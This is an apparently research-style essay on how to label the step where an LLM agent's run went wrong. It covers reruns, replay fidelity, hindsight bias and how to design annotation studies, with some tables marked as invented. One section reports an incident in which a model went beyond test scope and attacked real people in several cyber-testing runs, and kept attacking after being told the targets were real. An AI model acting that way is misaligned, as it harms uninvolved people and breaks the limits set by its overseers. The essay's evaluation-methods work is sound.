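The two replacements at step 34 gave scores of 60 and 20 points. Some of that gap could be chance, but a rerun always tests a step together with a particular correction. If the correction is poor, the rerun can fail even when the original step was a mistake. The larger refund at step 42 even prevented a recovery that the agent managed in three of five attempts without help.

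### Two labels on one run

In the run with the two customer lists, the agent matched customers by name instead of account number at step 5 of 20, then overwrote the original lists at step 18. Suppose one annotator marks step 5 and another marks step 18. If the earliest decisive error is step 5, the second label has a signed offset of (18 − 5) / 20 = +0.65.

To check, a team restarts the run at step 5 with matching by account number, and at step 18 with a comparison of the merged list against the originals. It also runs a placebo at each step. If p₁ is the success rate after the correction, p₀ the success rate after the original action and k the number of continuations for each, the standard error of the effect is approximately

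√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / k].

The results below are invented.

| Restart at | k | p₁ | p₀ | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 5 | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 28 points |
| Step 18 | 5 | 60% | 0% | 60 points | 22 points |
| Step 5 | 50 | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 9 points |
| Step 18 | 50 | 54% | 0% | 54 points | 7 points |

With five continuations, step 18 looks better by 20 points, but the standard error of that difference is 36 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the formula treats a result of 0 out of 5 as exact. Five continuations per step can be enough for an average over 62 runs, as in ReplayRCA, but they are weak evidence about a single label.

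With 50 continuations, both corrections clearly work, and the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 11. More reruns might show that one effect is slightly larger, but that wouldn't settle which annotator is right, because the answer depends on the labeling guideline. If the guideline is to label the earliest decisive error, the answer is step 5, as long as no earlier correction also has a large effect. If it is to label the last chance to recover, step 18 is the better answer, unless a correction at step 19 or 20 could still save the task.

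Reruns are more decisive when a label is plainly wrong. If an annotator had marked step 12, where the agent misspelled a heading, and correcting the spelling left the success rate at 30%, the label would fail the test.

Testing every step of this run with 50 corrected and 50 placebo continuations per step would take 2,000 continuations. Canale and Soulis used 6,258 for their entire study. Most teams will have to limit testing to the steps that annotators disagree about, plus a few earlier ones.

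### Other kinds of rerun

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step without needing anyone to supply a correction. The method keeps everything before the step fixed and repeatedly has the agent choose again at that step and continue from there. If the outcome is often better than in the original run, the choice at that step may have mattered.

When the agent redoes a step, it also makes all its later choices again. Redoing a harmless early step can therefore seem to rescue the run because the agent happens to avoid a serious mistake later. To account for this, Shah selects the latest step at which redoing the choice still has a statistically clear effect. In the customer-list run, that would be step 18, if the agent sometimes decides not to overwrite the lists. That step is close to the last chance to recover, so good labels of the earliest error would look too early when compared with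 it.

Shah also handles failures that need two mistakes. Suppose an agent deletes a backup at step 4 and overwrites the original file at step 11, and the file is lost only because it did both. Correcting either step saves the file, so each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over the cases where the other step stays as it was and where the agent chooses it again. Assume that the agent makes each mistake 30% of the time. If it chooses both steps again, the file is lost with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one mistake stays fixed, the probability is 0.30, and if both do, it is 1. Each step's share is then

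½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 in an artificial test of this kind. Both tests that Shah reports used simple synthetic models with a known answer, so we don't yet know how well the method works on real agent runs.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *DoVer* that an agent team often makes several attempts within one run, each with a new plan. They split the run where the team replans, have a model suggest a faulty step in each attempt, edit the plan or instruction at that step, and continue the run from there. This turned 18% and 28% of failures into successes on two sets of everyday research tasks, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. These raw success rates may include some runs that would have succeeded on a second try without the edit.

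The edits confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suggested explanations, depending on the tasks. A rerun that still fails counts as a refutation only if the agents carried out the edit. Ma and colleagues also found that any of several edits could repair the same run, which is a problem for any scheme that accepts only one step as correct.

They also reread 29 of the Who&When runs and judged the labels uncertain in 14. Nine of those runs contained several attempts with separate errors, and in seven they saw no clear error at the labelled step; some runs had more than one problem. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the others. Their rereading is also a judgement made after the fact. They reread the runs after comparing model answers with the labels, which may have made them readier to doubt labels the models disagreed with.

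| Method | What changes at the step | What the result is compared with | Step it tends to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale and Soulis | One action | The original action at the same step | Any step where one correction works |
| Shah | The agent chooses again | The original failed run | The last step where choosing again helps |
| Ma and colleagues | A plan or an instruction | The original failed run | Any step where an edit works, sometimes several |
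| Who&When Pro | A planted error | The original successful run | The planted step |
| Shen and colleagues | Nothing | Success rates from other steps | The step with the largest drop |

Chance can also affect tests that plant an error in a successful run, because the run may fail when replayed even if nothing has changed. *VERSE* therefore replays the untouched run first and plants an error only if that replay succeeds. It counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds.

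### When the restored run is not the same run

All these methods assume that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested that assumption on 24 states in which tools sometimes failed at random. They saved each state, restored it and ran a fixed series of actions without a language model. The saved and restored copies had identical standard digital fingerprints, but the restored runs differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

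The saved state left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Each restored run drew different random numbers than the live run had, so a tool that worked in the live run could fail in the restored one. Five restored copies of each state agreed every time, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, all 24 matched the live run.

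The final grade was the same in every case. A comparison between a correction and a placebo can still be fair if both start from the same restored state, but its result may not apply to the run that the annotator read.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A replay passed if its printed output, database changes and test result all matched the original. Under the recorded settings, 42 runs passed, and 68 passed when they reset the random-number generator before every interaction. Most of the difference came from the text of messages about expired login tokens. When they ignored printed output, the difference fell from 26 runs to 4.

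A strict check can also leave an unrepresentative sample. Under the recorded settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed, but only 1 of the 30 runs with more than one did. Longer runs also failed the check more often, so a team that discarded every mismatch would test its labels mainly on short, simple runs.

Two restorations of the same run can pass all the checks and still differ. In one case, they held different login tokens, and after the same logout command only one could still change the database. An agent would have faced different problems depending on which state it continued from. Liu and Lu did not measure how often such differences change the result of a repair.

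Canale and Soulis avoid most of this by using a simulated shop in which the same actions always give the same responses. Researchers can't control the responses this way when an agent works on live websites or sends real messages. Shah adds that commercial models can give different answers to identical input even at settings meant to prevent this, which is one reason to repeat each continuation.

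Reruns also work less well as agents improve. In 210 attempts to collect failures from a stronger agent, Canale and Soulis found only three tasks that the agent failed repeatedly. When they restarted those runs with the original action as a placebo, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. If the placebo succeeds 80% of the time, even a perfect correction can add only 20 percentage points, and confirming such a small effect takes many more continuations.

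### The best repair may not be the cause

A rerun finds steps where a correction works, but the step where it works best may not be where the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy could fix the run, and so could making it issue the right amount. The later correction may even score higher, because the agent has fewer steps left to make another mistake. A team that always chose the highest-scoring step would then label failures too late, even without human bias.

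*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) records the origin of a failure, meaning the earliest step where the run deviated in a way that led to it. It compares these origins with the human labels in 88 Who&When runs, and treats an origin at or before the labelled step as consistent with the label and a later origin as a real disagreement. This comparison needs no further labelling once both steps are recorded, and it can reveal contradictions that an average offset would hide.

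A rerun also cannot show what was foreseeable, because the person or model proposing the correction has usually read the whole run. The placebo does not remove this advantage, because it controls only for luck.

Canale and Soulis came closer with a second experiment, in which models watched runs unfold without knowing how they would end. Before each irreversible action, a model could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could make only one replacement per run. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed the failed runs afterwards, but only 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. It often used its one replacement early, to make the agent look something up, and the agent could then repeat its mistake later.

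The three other models in this comparison showed no reliable difference between the two roles. The live supervisors also had fewer steps to choose from, although most of GPT-6.1 Sol's later diagnoses named steps it could have chosen live. The experiment gives some evidence, from one model, that finding a mistake in a failed run can be easier than recognising it in time. Deciding whether the agent should have recognised the mistake still takes judgement.

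### An explanation that seemed obvious afterwards

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. These settings made an attack possible, but the model stayed within scope in the other 34 runs, so someone who knew only the settings would have had little reason to predict an attack in any particular run. Soon after the incident, the software developer Simon Willison nevertheless wrote that the settings made the attacks "entirely unsurprising".

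In its written reasoning, the model often described its targets as simulated, which suggested another explanation for the attack. If it believed this, the attack looks like an honest misunderstanding, and an annotator could easily mark the step where the model concluded that its targets were simulated as the decisive error. In its first report in August, AISI more carefully described the evidence about what the model believed as mixed.

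AISI then replayed the scenario in a simulation and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. If the misunderstanding had caused the attacks, correcting it should have made them rarer, but AISI (2026) reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that the attack rate did not fall. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, add that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

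Correcting the sentence about simulated targets did not make the attacks any less frequent in the replay. This counts against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought nobody real would be affected, even though that sentence was the easiest part of the record to turn into an explanation. The replay doesn't prove that the model's beliefs were irrelevant, because it took place in a simulation and the model may not have accepted what it was told.

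## Running a labelling study that measures and limits the bias

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied what annotators of agent runs knew about the outcome. A team that wants to know how much hindsight biases its labels will have to run that experiment itself.

Shen and colleagues came closest to measuring the bias, by having one annotator label runs without knowing how they ended. The annotator marked a mistake in only one of the 10 successful runs and found none in seven of the 30 failed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the same pages, also without the outcomes, and gave the same answer as the human on 15 of the 30 failed runs. But nobody labelled these runs knowing the outcomes, so there are no labels to compare these with.

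Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 players of a naval game who divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI adviser for each role. After a bad result, players often misjudged which decisions had caused it and tended to blame one of the two advisers. Every player saw the final score, so the study can't show how they would have assigned blame without it.

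### Choosing the runs

The study needs failed runs with a reference step that doesn't come from another reader. Reruns can supply one, but they take a lot of compute and locate the step imprecisely. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations per run. In simulations, their procedure found the exact step with the largest drop in the success rate only 28% of the time, and came within three steps 47% of the time. The exact rate rose to 39% on runs where a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss, but only 17 of their 47 runs were like that. A planted error gives an exact reference with little compute, although readers may recognise it by its wording. A sensible compromise is to use both kinds of run and analyse them separately.

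The set should also include successful runs. Without them, annotators who don't know the outcome will soon assume that every run failed. Successful runs also show how often people mark mistakes that aren't there. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports this problem in a language model that saw only a customer's request and the agent's final reply. The model flagged 45% of the runs with a planted fault that had left the task's outcome intact, but its rate for the clean runs they were made from was only 4.8 percentage points lower. A team that plants errors should therefore have people read the clean originals too, and subtract the rate at which they flag those from the rate for the altered runs.

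Each annotator should see only one version of a run, because people who see both may repeat their first answer, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did.

### Three comparisons

Each of the three effects needs its own comparison, in which the two groups differ in only one respect.

| Effect | What both groups see | What differs | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | Every step of the run | Only one group reads the test result | Signed offset and rated foreseeability |
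| Outcome bias | The opening of a run, and how often the agent succeeds from there | One group reads that the run passed, the other that it failed | Rating of one step in the opening |
| Recency effect | The run up to a late error message, and the fact that it failed | The message is visible or hidden | Signed offset |

Annotators who haven't read the test result should guess it after labelling and say how sure they are. If nearly all of them correctly guess that the run failed, they had much the same information as the annotators who read the result, and similar labels from the two groups would be weak evidence about hindsight bias.

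Everyone should also rate how likely failure looked at one particular step, given what the agent had seen by then. The researchers have to choose that step, because if people each rated the step they had marked, they would be rating different things. A labelling team can then restart the agent repeatedly after the chosen step and count how often it fails, whereas Fischhoff had no way to measure the true chance of a British victory over the Gurkhas. The measured rate shows whether either group's estimates are realistic, though it doesn't settle what the agent could have known.

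The outcome-bias comparison uses two endings to the same opening. The team restores a run to a chosen point and lets the agent continue from there repeatedly, until at least one attempt has succeeded and one has failed. Two groups of labellers read the opening and learn, for example, that the agent succeeded in 12 of 24 continuations. One group then reads that this attempt passed and the other reads that it failed, which are both true because they refer to different attempts. Everyone rates the same step in the opening on Baron and Hershey's scale from −3 to 3.

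Stating the success rate leaves little for hindsight to distort. The result also gives no information about the quality of the opening, because the same opening led to both success and failure. Annotators should read the result in a sentence and not see the remaining steps, since a failed ending might reveal a real flaw in the opening that a successful one happened to hide. Suitable openings may be hard to find. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the stronger agent had between two and six successes in eight attempts on only 21 of 150 tasks, and the weaker agent did on 44.

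To test how a late error message affects labels, the team ends both versions of the run at the step that contains the message, because the agent's later reactions would reveal the error. In the Git run, one group of labellers would see the error at step 23 and the other would see a note that the output is hidden.

Hiding the message tests whether a visible symptom attracts the label, which is only part of what people mean by recency. To test order alone, a team needs two independent mistakes that could have happened in either order, such as the flight on the wrong date and the hotel above the budget. Half the annotators see the flight booked first, half see the hotel booked first, and all say which mistake mattered more. Annotators show a recency effect if they tend to choose whichever mistake came later.

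### How many runs the study needs

Suppose two people label the same run, and only one of them knows the result. Their labels give one paired difference:

d = (label with the result − label without it) / length of the run.

The reference step cancels out of this difference, so an imprecise reference doesn't affect the estimate of how far the result moved the label. The team still needs the reference to judge which label is more accurate.

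The number of runs depends on the average shift the team wants to detect, δ, and the standard deviation of the paired differences, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)².

A shift of 0.05 is two steps in a 40-step run. If σ is 0.3, the study needs 7.84 × 36, or about 282, runs to detect it. Detecting a shift of 0.10 would take only about 71 runs. The value of σ is an assumption, and a pilot with a few dozen runs would give a better estimate.

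Two things can raise the number of runs needed. If half of the annotators who aren't told the result work out that the run failed, a true shift of 0.05 may appear as 0.025, which takes about 1,130 runs to detect. Annotators may also answer "no mistake", which leaves no step to compare. At the rate of the annotator in the study by Shen and colleagues (7 of 30), a team would need about 370 runs to get 282 pairs. The team should also report the share of "no mistake" answers in each group, because people who know that a run failed may be less willing to give that answer.

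If each group labels every run once, 282 runs require 564 labels. The Who&When experts spent about 27 minutes on each failure, so 564 labels would take roughly 260 hours at their pace. If suitable runs are harder to find than annotators, the team can instead collect two labels per group on each of 141 runs. This takes the same number of labels and gives about the same precision, as long as knowing the result shifts the label by a similar amount in every run.

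### Reading the results

The results below are invented. The margins are for 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Measure | First group | Second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result withheld / told | Signed offset | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.06 ± 0.035 |
| Result withheld / told | Distance from the reference, ignoring direction | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Result withheld / told | How likely failure looked (0–100) | 38 | 51 | +13 ± 4 |
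| Run passed / failed | Rating of the same step (−3 to 3) | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Error message hidden / shown | Signed offset | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.08 ± 0.035 |

Labels are late even when annotators don't know the result, so knowing the result can't be the only cause. Knowing the result makes labels later by another 0.06 of the run's length, or about two and a half steps in a 40-step run.

But knowing the result does not clearly make the labels less accurate. The average distance from the reference is slightly smaller for people who knew the result, and the margin of error on the difference includes zero. This can happen if the labels made without the result are more scattered, so that early and late errors partly cancel in the average offset. A team that looked only at the signed offset would conclude that it should always withhold the result, which these figures don't support.

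People who knew the result rated failure 13 points more likely than people who didn't, and that difference is hindsight bias. If the agent failed in 45% of reruns from that step, then people who knew the result overestimated the chance of failure by 6 points, and people who didn't know it underestimated the chance by 7 points, even though they had no hindsight bias.

The 0.6 drop in rating is outcome bias, since both groups judged the same step with the same stated chance of success. It doesn't necessarily change any labels, because both averages are still above zero.

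The visible error message shifted labels about as much as the test result did, so the team could try giving annotators a separate field for the first visible sign of a problem before reorganising its whole process around withholding results.

### Labelling once before learning the result

Forensic scientists have a procedure called sequential unmasking for a similar problem. A DNA analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene and records the conclusion before seeing the suspect's profile. The analyst may revise the conclusion afterwards, but both versions stay in the record. The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues later adapted the procedure to other kinds of forensic comparison.

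The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for this solution. In 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years before, and described it as the pair from a famous misidentification. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. The experiment shows that background information can change an expert's judgement, but it was small and did not test unmasking.

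In a labelling project, the annotator would read the run without seeing the test result. They would record the step where they think the run went wrong, a confidence rating and a short reason, then lock the answer. The team would then reveal the result, and the annotator could add a second label and explain the change.

Teams have used similar procedures on agents' work, though for other purposes. For *RITE* (2026), three people judged each of 100 runs and locked their answers before seeing the software's labels. This kept those labels from influencing them, but it didn't protect them from hindsight, because they had the correct reference evidence from the start. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the annotators were coding agents, which read the first part of each item before the part they had to predict. An indexing error put the hidden part into nine of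 the first-stage files, and a fresh annotator had to redo them. Files for a first reading of agent runs need checking for similar leaks, because a folder name or the agent's closing summary can reveal the result.

How much labellers change their labels after learning a run's result is a poor measure of hindsight bias. They may stick to their first label, which makes the bias look too small, or they may correct an ordinary oversight on the second reading, which makes it look too large. A control group that rereads the run without learning the result would show how much labels change from rereading alone.

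### Listing reasons

In 1988, Arkes and colleagues asked 194 neuropsychologists to read a case history and estimate the probabilities of three diagnoses. Some knew the correct diagnosis and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they also had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* adds that, in work by Hirt and Markman, considering any alternative outcome helped about as much as considering the opposite one. It also notes that there is limited evidence that the method improves clinical reasoning.

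The method may not carry over to step labels. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that it may work because people who have considered two possibilities choose an answer between them. That moderates an overconfident probability, but it makes no sense for a step number. In the run with the two customer lists, a labeller who chose the midpoint between step 5 and step 18 would land on about step 12, where the agent misspelled a heading.

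The method therefore seems better suited to the foreseeability rating. Before giving it, annotators could write one reason why the agent might still have succeeded after that step. Asking for many reasons could increase the bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that people asked to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people asked to list two. Struggling to think of ten probably made the actual outcome seem inevitable. *Complexity in simulation-based education* describes the same mechanism, noting that an explanation that comes easily strengthens hindsight bias.

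### Warnings and reading direction

Telling people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it often fails. Pohl and Hell found in 1996 that people who had received a full explanation of the bias showed as much of it as people who hadn't. Kamin and Rachlinski gave some mock jurors an instruction designed to counteract hindsight, but these jurors' verdicts did not differ reliably from the others'.

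More extensive training doesn't necessarily help either. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, about 400 people later remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their actual performance than it had been. The shift was about a third of a standard deviation, and training did not reliably reduce it. That is unsurprising, because the training was meant to help people decide when to rely on external aids. But the shift is a good reason to write the first label down, because a written label doesn't change with memory.

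Unlike a warning about hindsight bias, a precise labelling rule tells annotators which evidence they may use. If the rule is "Judge this step only on the output printed before it", someone can check whether annotators followed it.

It is unclear whether tracing backwards from the failure makes labels better or worse, and the only direct comparison tested a language model rather than people. The diagnostic system in *SearchAuditor* reads each failed run in three ways (as a whole, backwards from unmet requirements and forwards in order) and weighs the three reports. On 300 runs, it picked exactly the same step as the annotators 49.0% of the time. Replacing the forward reading with a second reading of the whole run lowered this to 45.0%. Replacing the backward reading instead lowered it only to 47.7%, or four fewer matches than the full system.

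This slightly favours reading forwards, but the annotators who supplied the reference labels knew that each run had failed. A reasonable procedure is to trace backwards to collect candidate steps, then read forwards from the earliest candidate and check what information the agent had at each candidate step.

### Separate marks and preserved disagreement

Nobody seems to have tested whether separate fields for the decisive error, the lock-in and the first visible sign make labels more accurate. Zhao and colleagues had all their annotators use separate fields, so there is no single-field group for comparison. A team could test this with little extra effort by giving half of its annotators a form with one field.

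Other projects don't require annotators to choose only a single exact step. SearchAuditor's annotators also mark the shortest stretch of the run in which every decision would be an acceptable answer, which helps separate real disagreements from minor ones over neighbouring steps. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators marked every step that contributed to the failure. If an agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search, they marked every repetition after the first. These labels describe the agent's conduct fairly, but a long string of repetitions near the end would pull the average marked step late. A team that measures offsets on such labels should use the earliest marked step in each run.

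When annotators disagree, many teams have them talk until they agree. Chen and colleagues did this for cases marked as uncertain, after a first round of independent labelling. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which labels how agents respond to risk, kept the individual answers alongside the final label. All three annotators agreed on 165 items, only two agreed on 67, and all three gave different answers on 11.

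Keeping individual labels preserves the spread of opinion, which a team can use to calculate σ for its next study and to see which runs deserve a rerun. Annotators shouldn't discuss the runs at all during the experiment, because one who has worked out the result could reveal it to the rest.

### Drafts written by language models

Model drafts are another possible source of bias. Qi and colleagues showed annotators three drafts for each run in TrajErrBench and reported how often each draft named the same step as the final label. They also tested the same models on the same runs without the details of the failure.

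| Model | Customer service: draft / without failure details | Coding: draft / without failure details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% / 45.3% | 48.8% / 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% / 52.5% | 31.4% / 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% / 41.5% | 55.8% / 10.5% |

The drafts match the final labels much more often than the later answers do. Details such as failing tests may lead models and people to the same step, or people may have adopted the drafts. Both are probably true to some extent, but the figures can't separate the two effects because every annotator saw the drafts.

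Qi and colleagues point out that no single model consistently determined the labels. That rules out annotators always following the same model, but they could still have picked whichever of the three drafts looked most convincing in each run. The share of labels that match at least one draft would be more informative, especially if compared with the same share for people who hadn't seen any drafts.

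In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how people review suggestions in a simpler task. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether people who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus.

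Three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people noticeably more careful with the other seven, and the bonus made no clear difference. People who had to supply the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement and 66% without). A labelling form that demands a written explanation only from people who change the draft could discourage changes in the same way. Asking for an explanation whether or not they change the draft would avoid this.

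People caught 82% of the spelling errors and misread digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. A draft that names the wrong step in an agent's run is much more like the second kind of error. The comparison isn't conclusive, because everyone saw a suggestion, and people might have found the tables with the second kind of error just as hard without one.

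People with a low opinion of AI were more accurate because they let fewer errors through. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes but could not assign them at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the difference.

To measure the pull of drafts, a team can give half of its annotators a draft that names an early step and the other half a draft that names a late one:

pull = (average label with the late draft − average label with the early draft) / (late step − early step).

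A pull of 0 means the draft had no influence, and 1 means people followed it completely. If drafts naming steps 5 and 18 of the customer-list run led to average labels of 8 and 12, the pull would be 4 / 13, or about 0.31. A third group without a draft would show whether accurate drafts help enough to justify the risk. Annotators who have seen a deliberately wrong draft should not produce labels for use outside the study.

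Drafts can also reveal results that the team is withholding from labellers. A model that was shown the failing tests will describe a failure in its draft, so anyone who reads the draft learns the outcome. For a first reading without the result, the team needs either no draft or one from a model that wasn't shown the result.

### What withholding the outcome can hide

An annotator may need to know the outcome to find the error. For example, one mistake was made by the agent that rounded totals to whole euros although the task asked for cents. Its report looks tidy, and a reader who has forgotten that instruction will see nothing wrong with it. A failed test that expected 14.37 and received 14 would show the reader the mistake. Some of the seven failed runs in which Shen and colleagues' annotator found no mistake may have been like this.

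Withholding the later steps too would hide more. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge actions in a simulated household, where an agent might have to heat a mug before putting it on a table. The models saw either the run only up to the action or the whole run without its outcome labels, and scored from 0 to 1 whether the action had helped. On actions that began a successful continuation, one model's average score rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when it could see the whole run, and the other five models' scores also rose. Some of that increase may be hindsight bias, since a model that sees the whole run can often tell that the run succeeded.

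The wording of the question also mattered. When the same model saw the whole run and judged whether each action had helped, it scored actions that achieved a subgoal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When it judged whether the task would succeed after each action, the gap was only 0.05, because the answer was the same for every step. People may not respond as these models did, but asking labellers about the step instead of the run takes no extra effort.

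The sensible default is to show labellers every step and withhold only the test result until they have given their first label. The team can then use the first label to judge what the agent should have noticed, and a second label, given with the result known, to find the step that caused the failure. A developer who only wants to repair the agent can skip the first label, since its main purpose is to keep the result from biasing the judgement of what the agent could have foreseen.

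Even when the result is withheld, a reader's label doesn't prove what caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a label based on reading a finished run, "blinded or not", cannot distinguish what caused the failure from what accompanied it. If the two readings of a run name different steps, rerunning the agent from each of those steps will usually be more informative than asking a third person to read the run.
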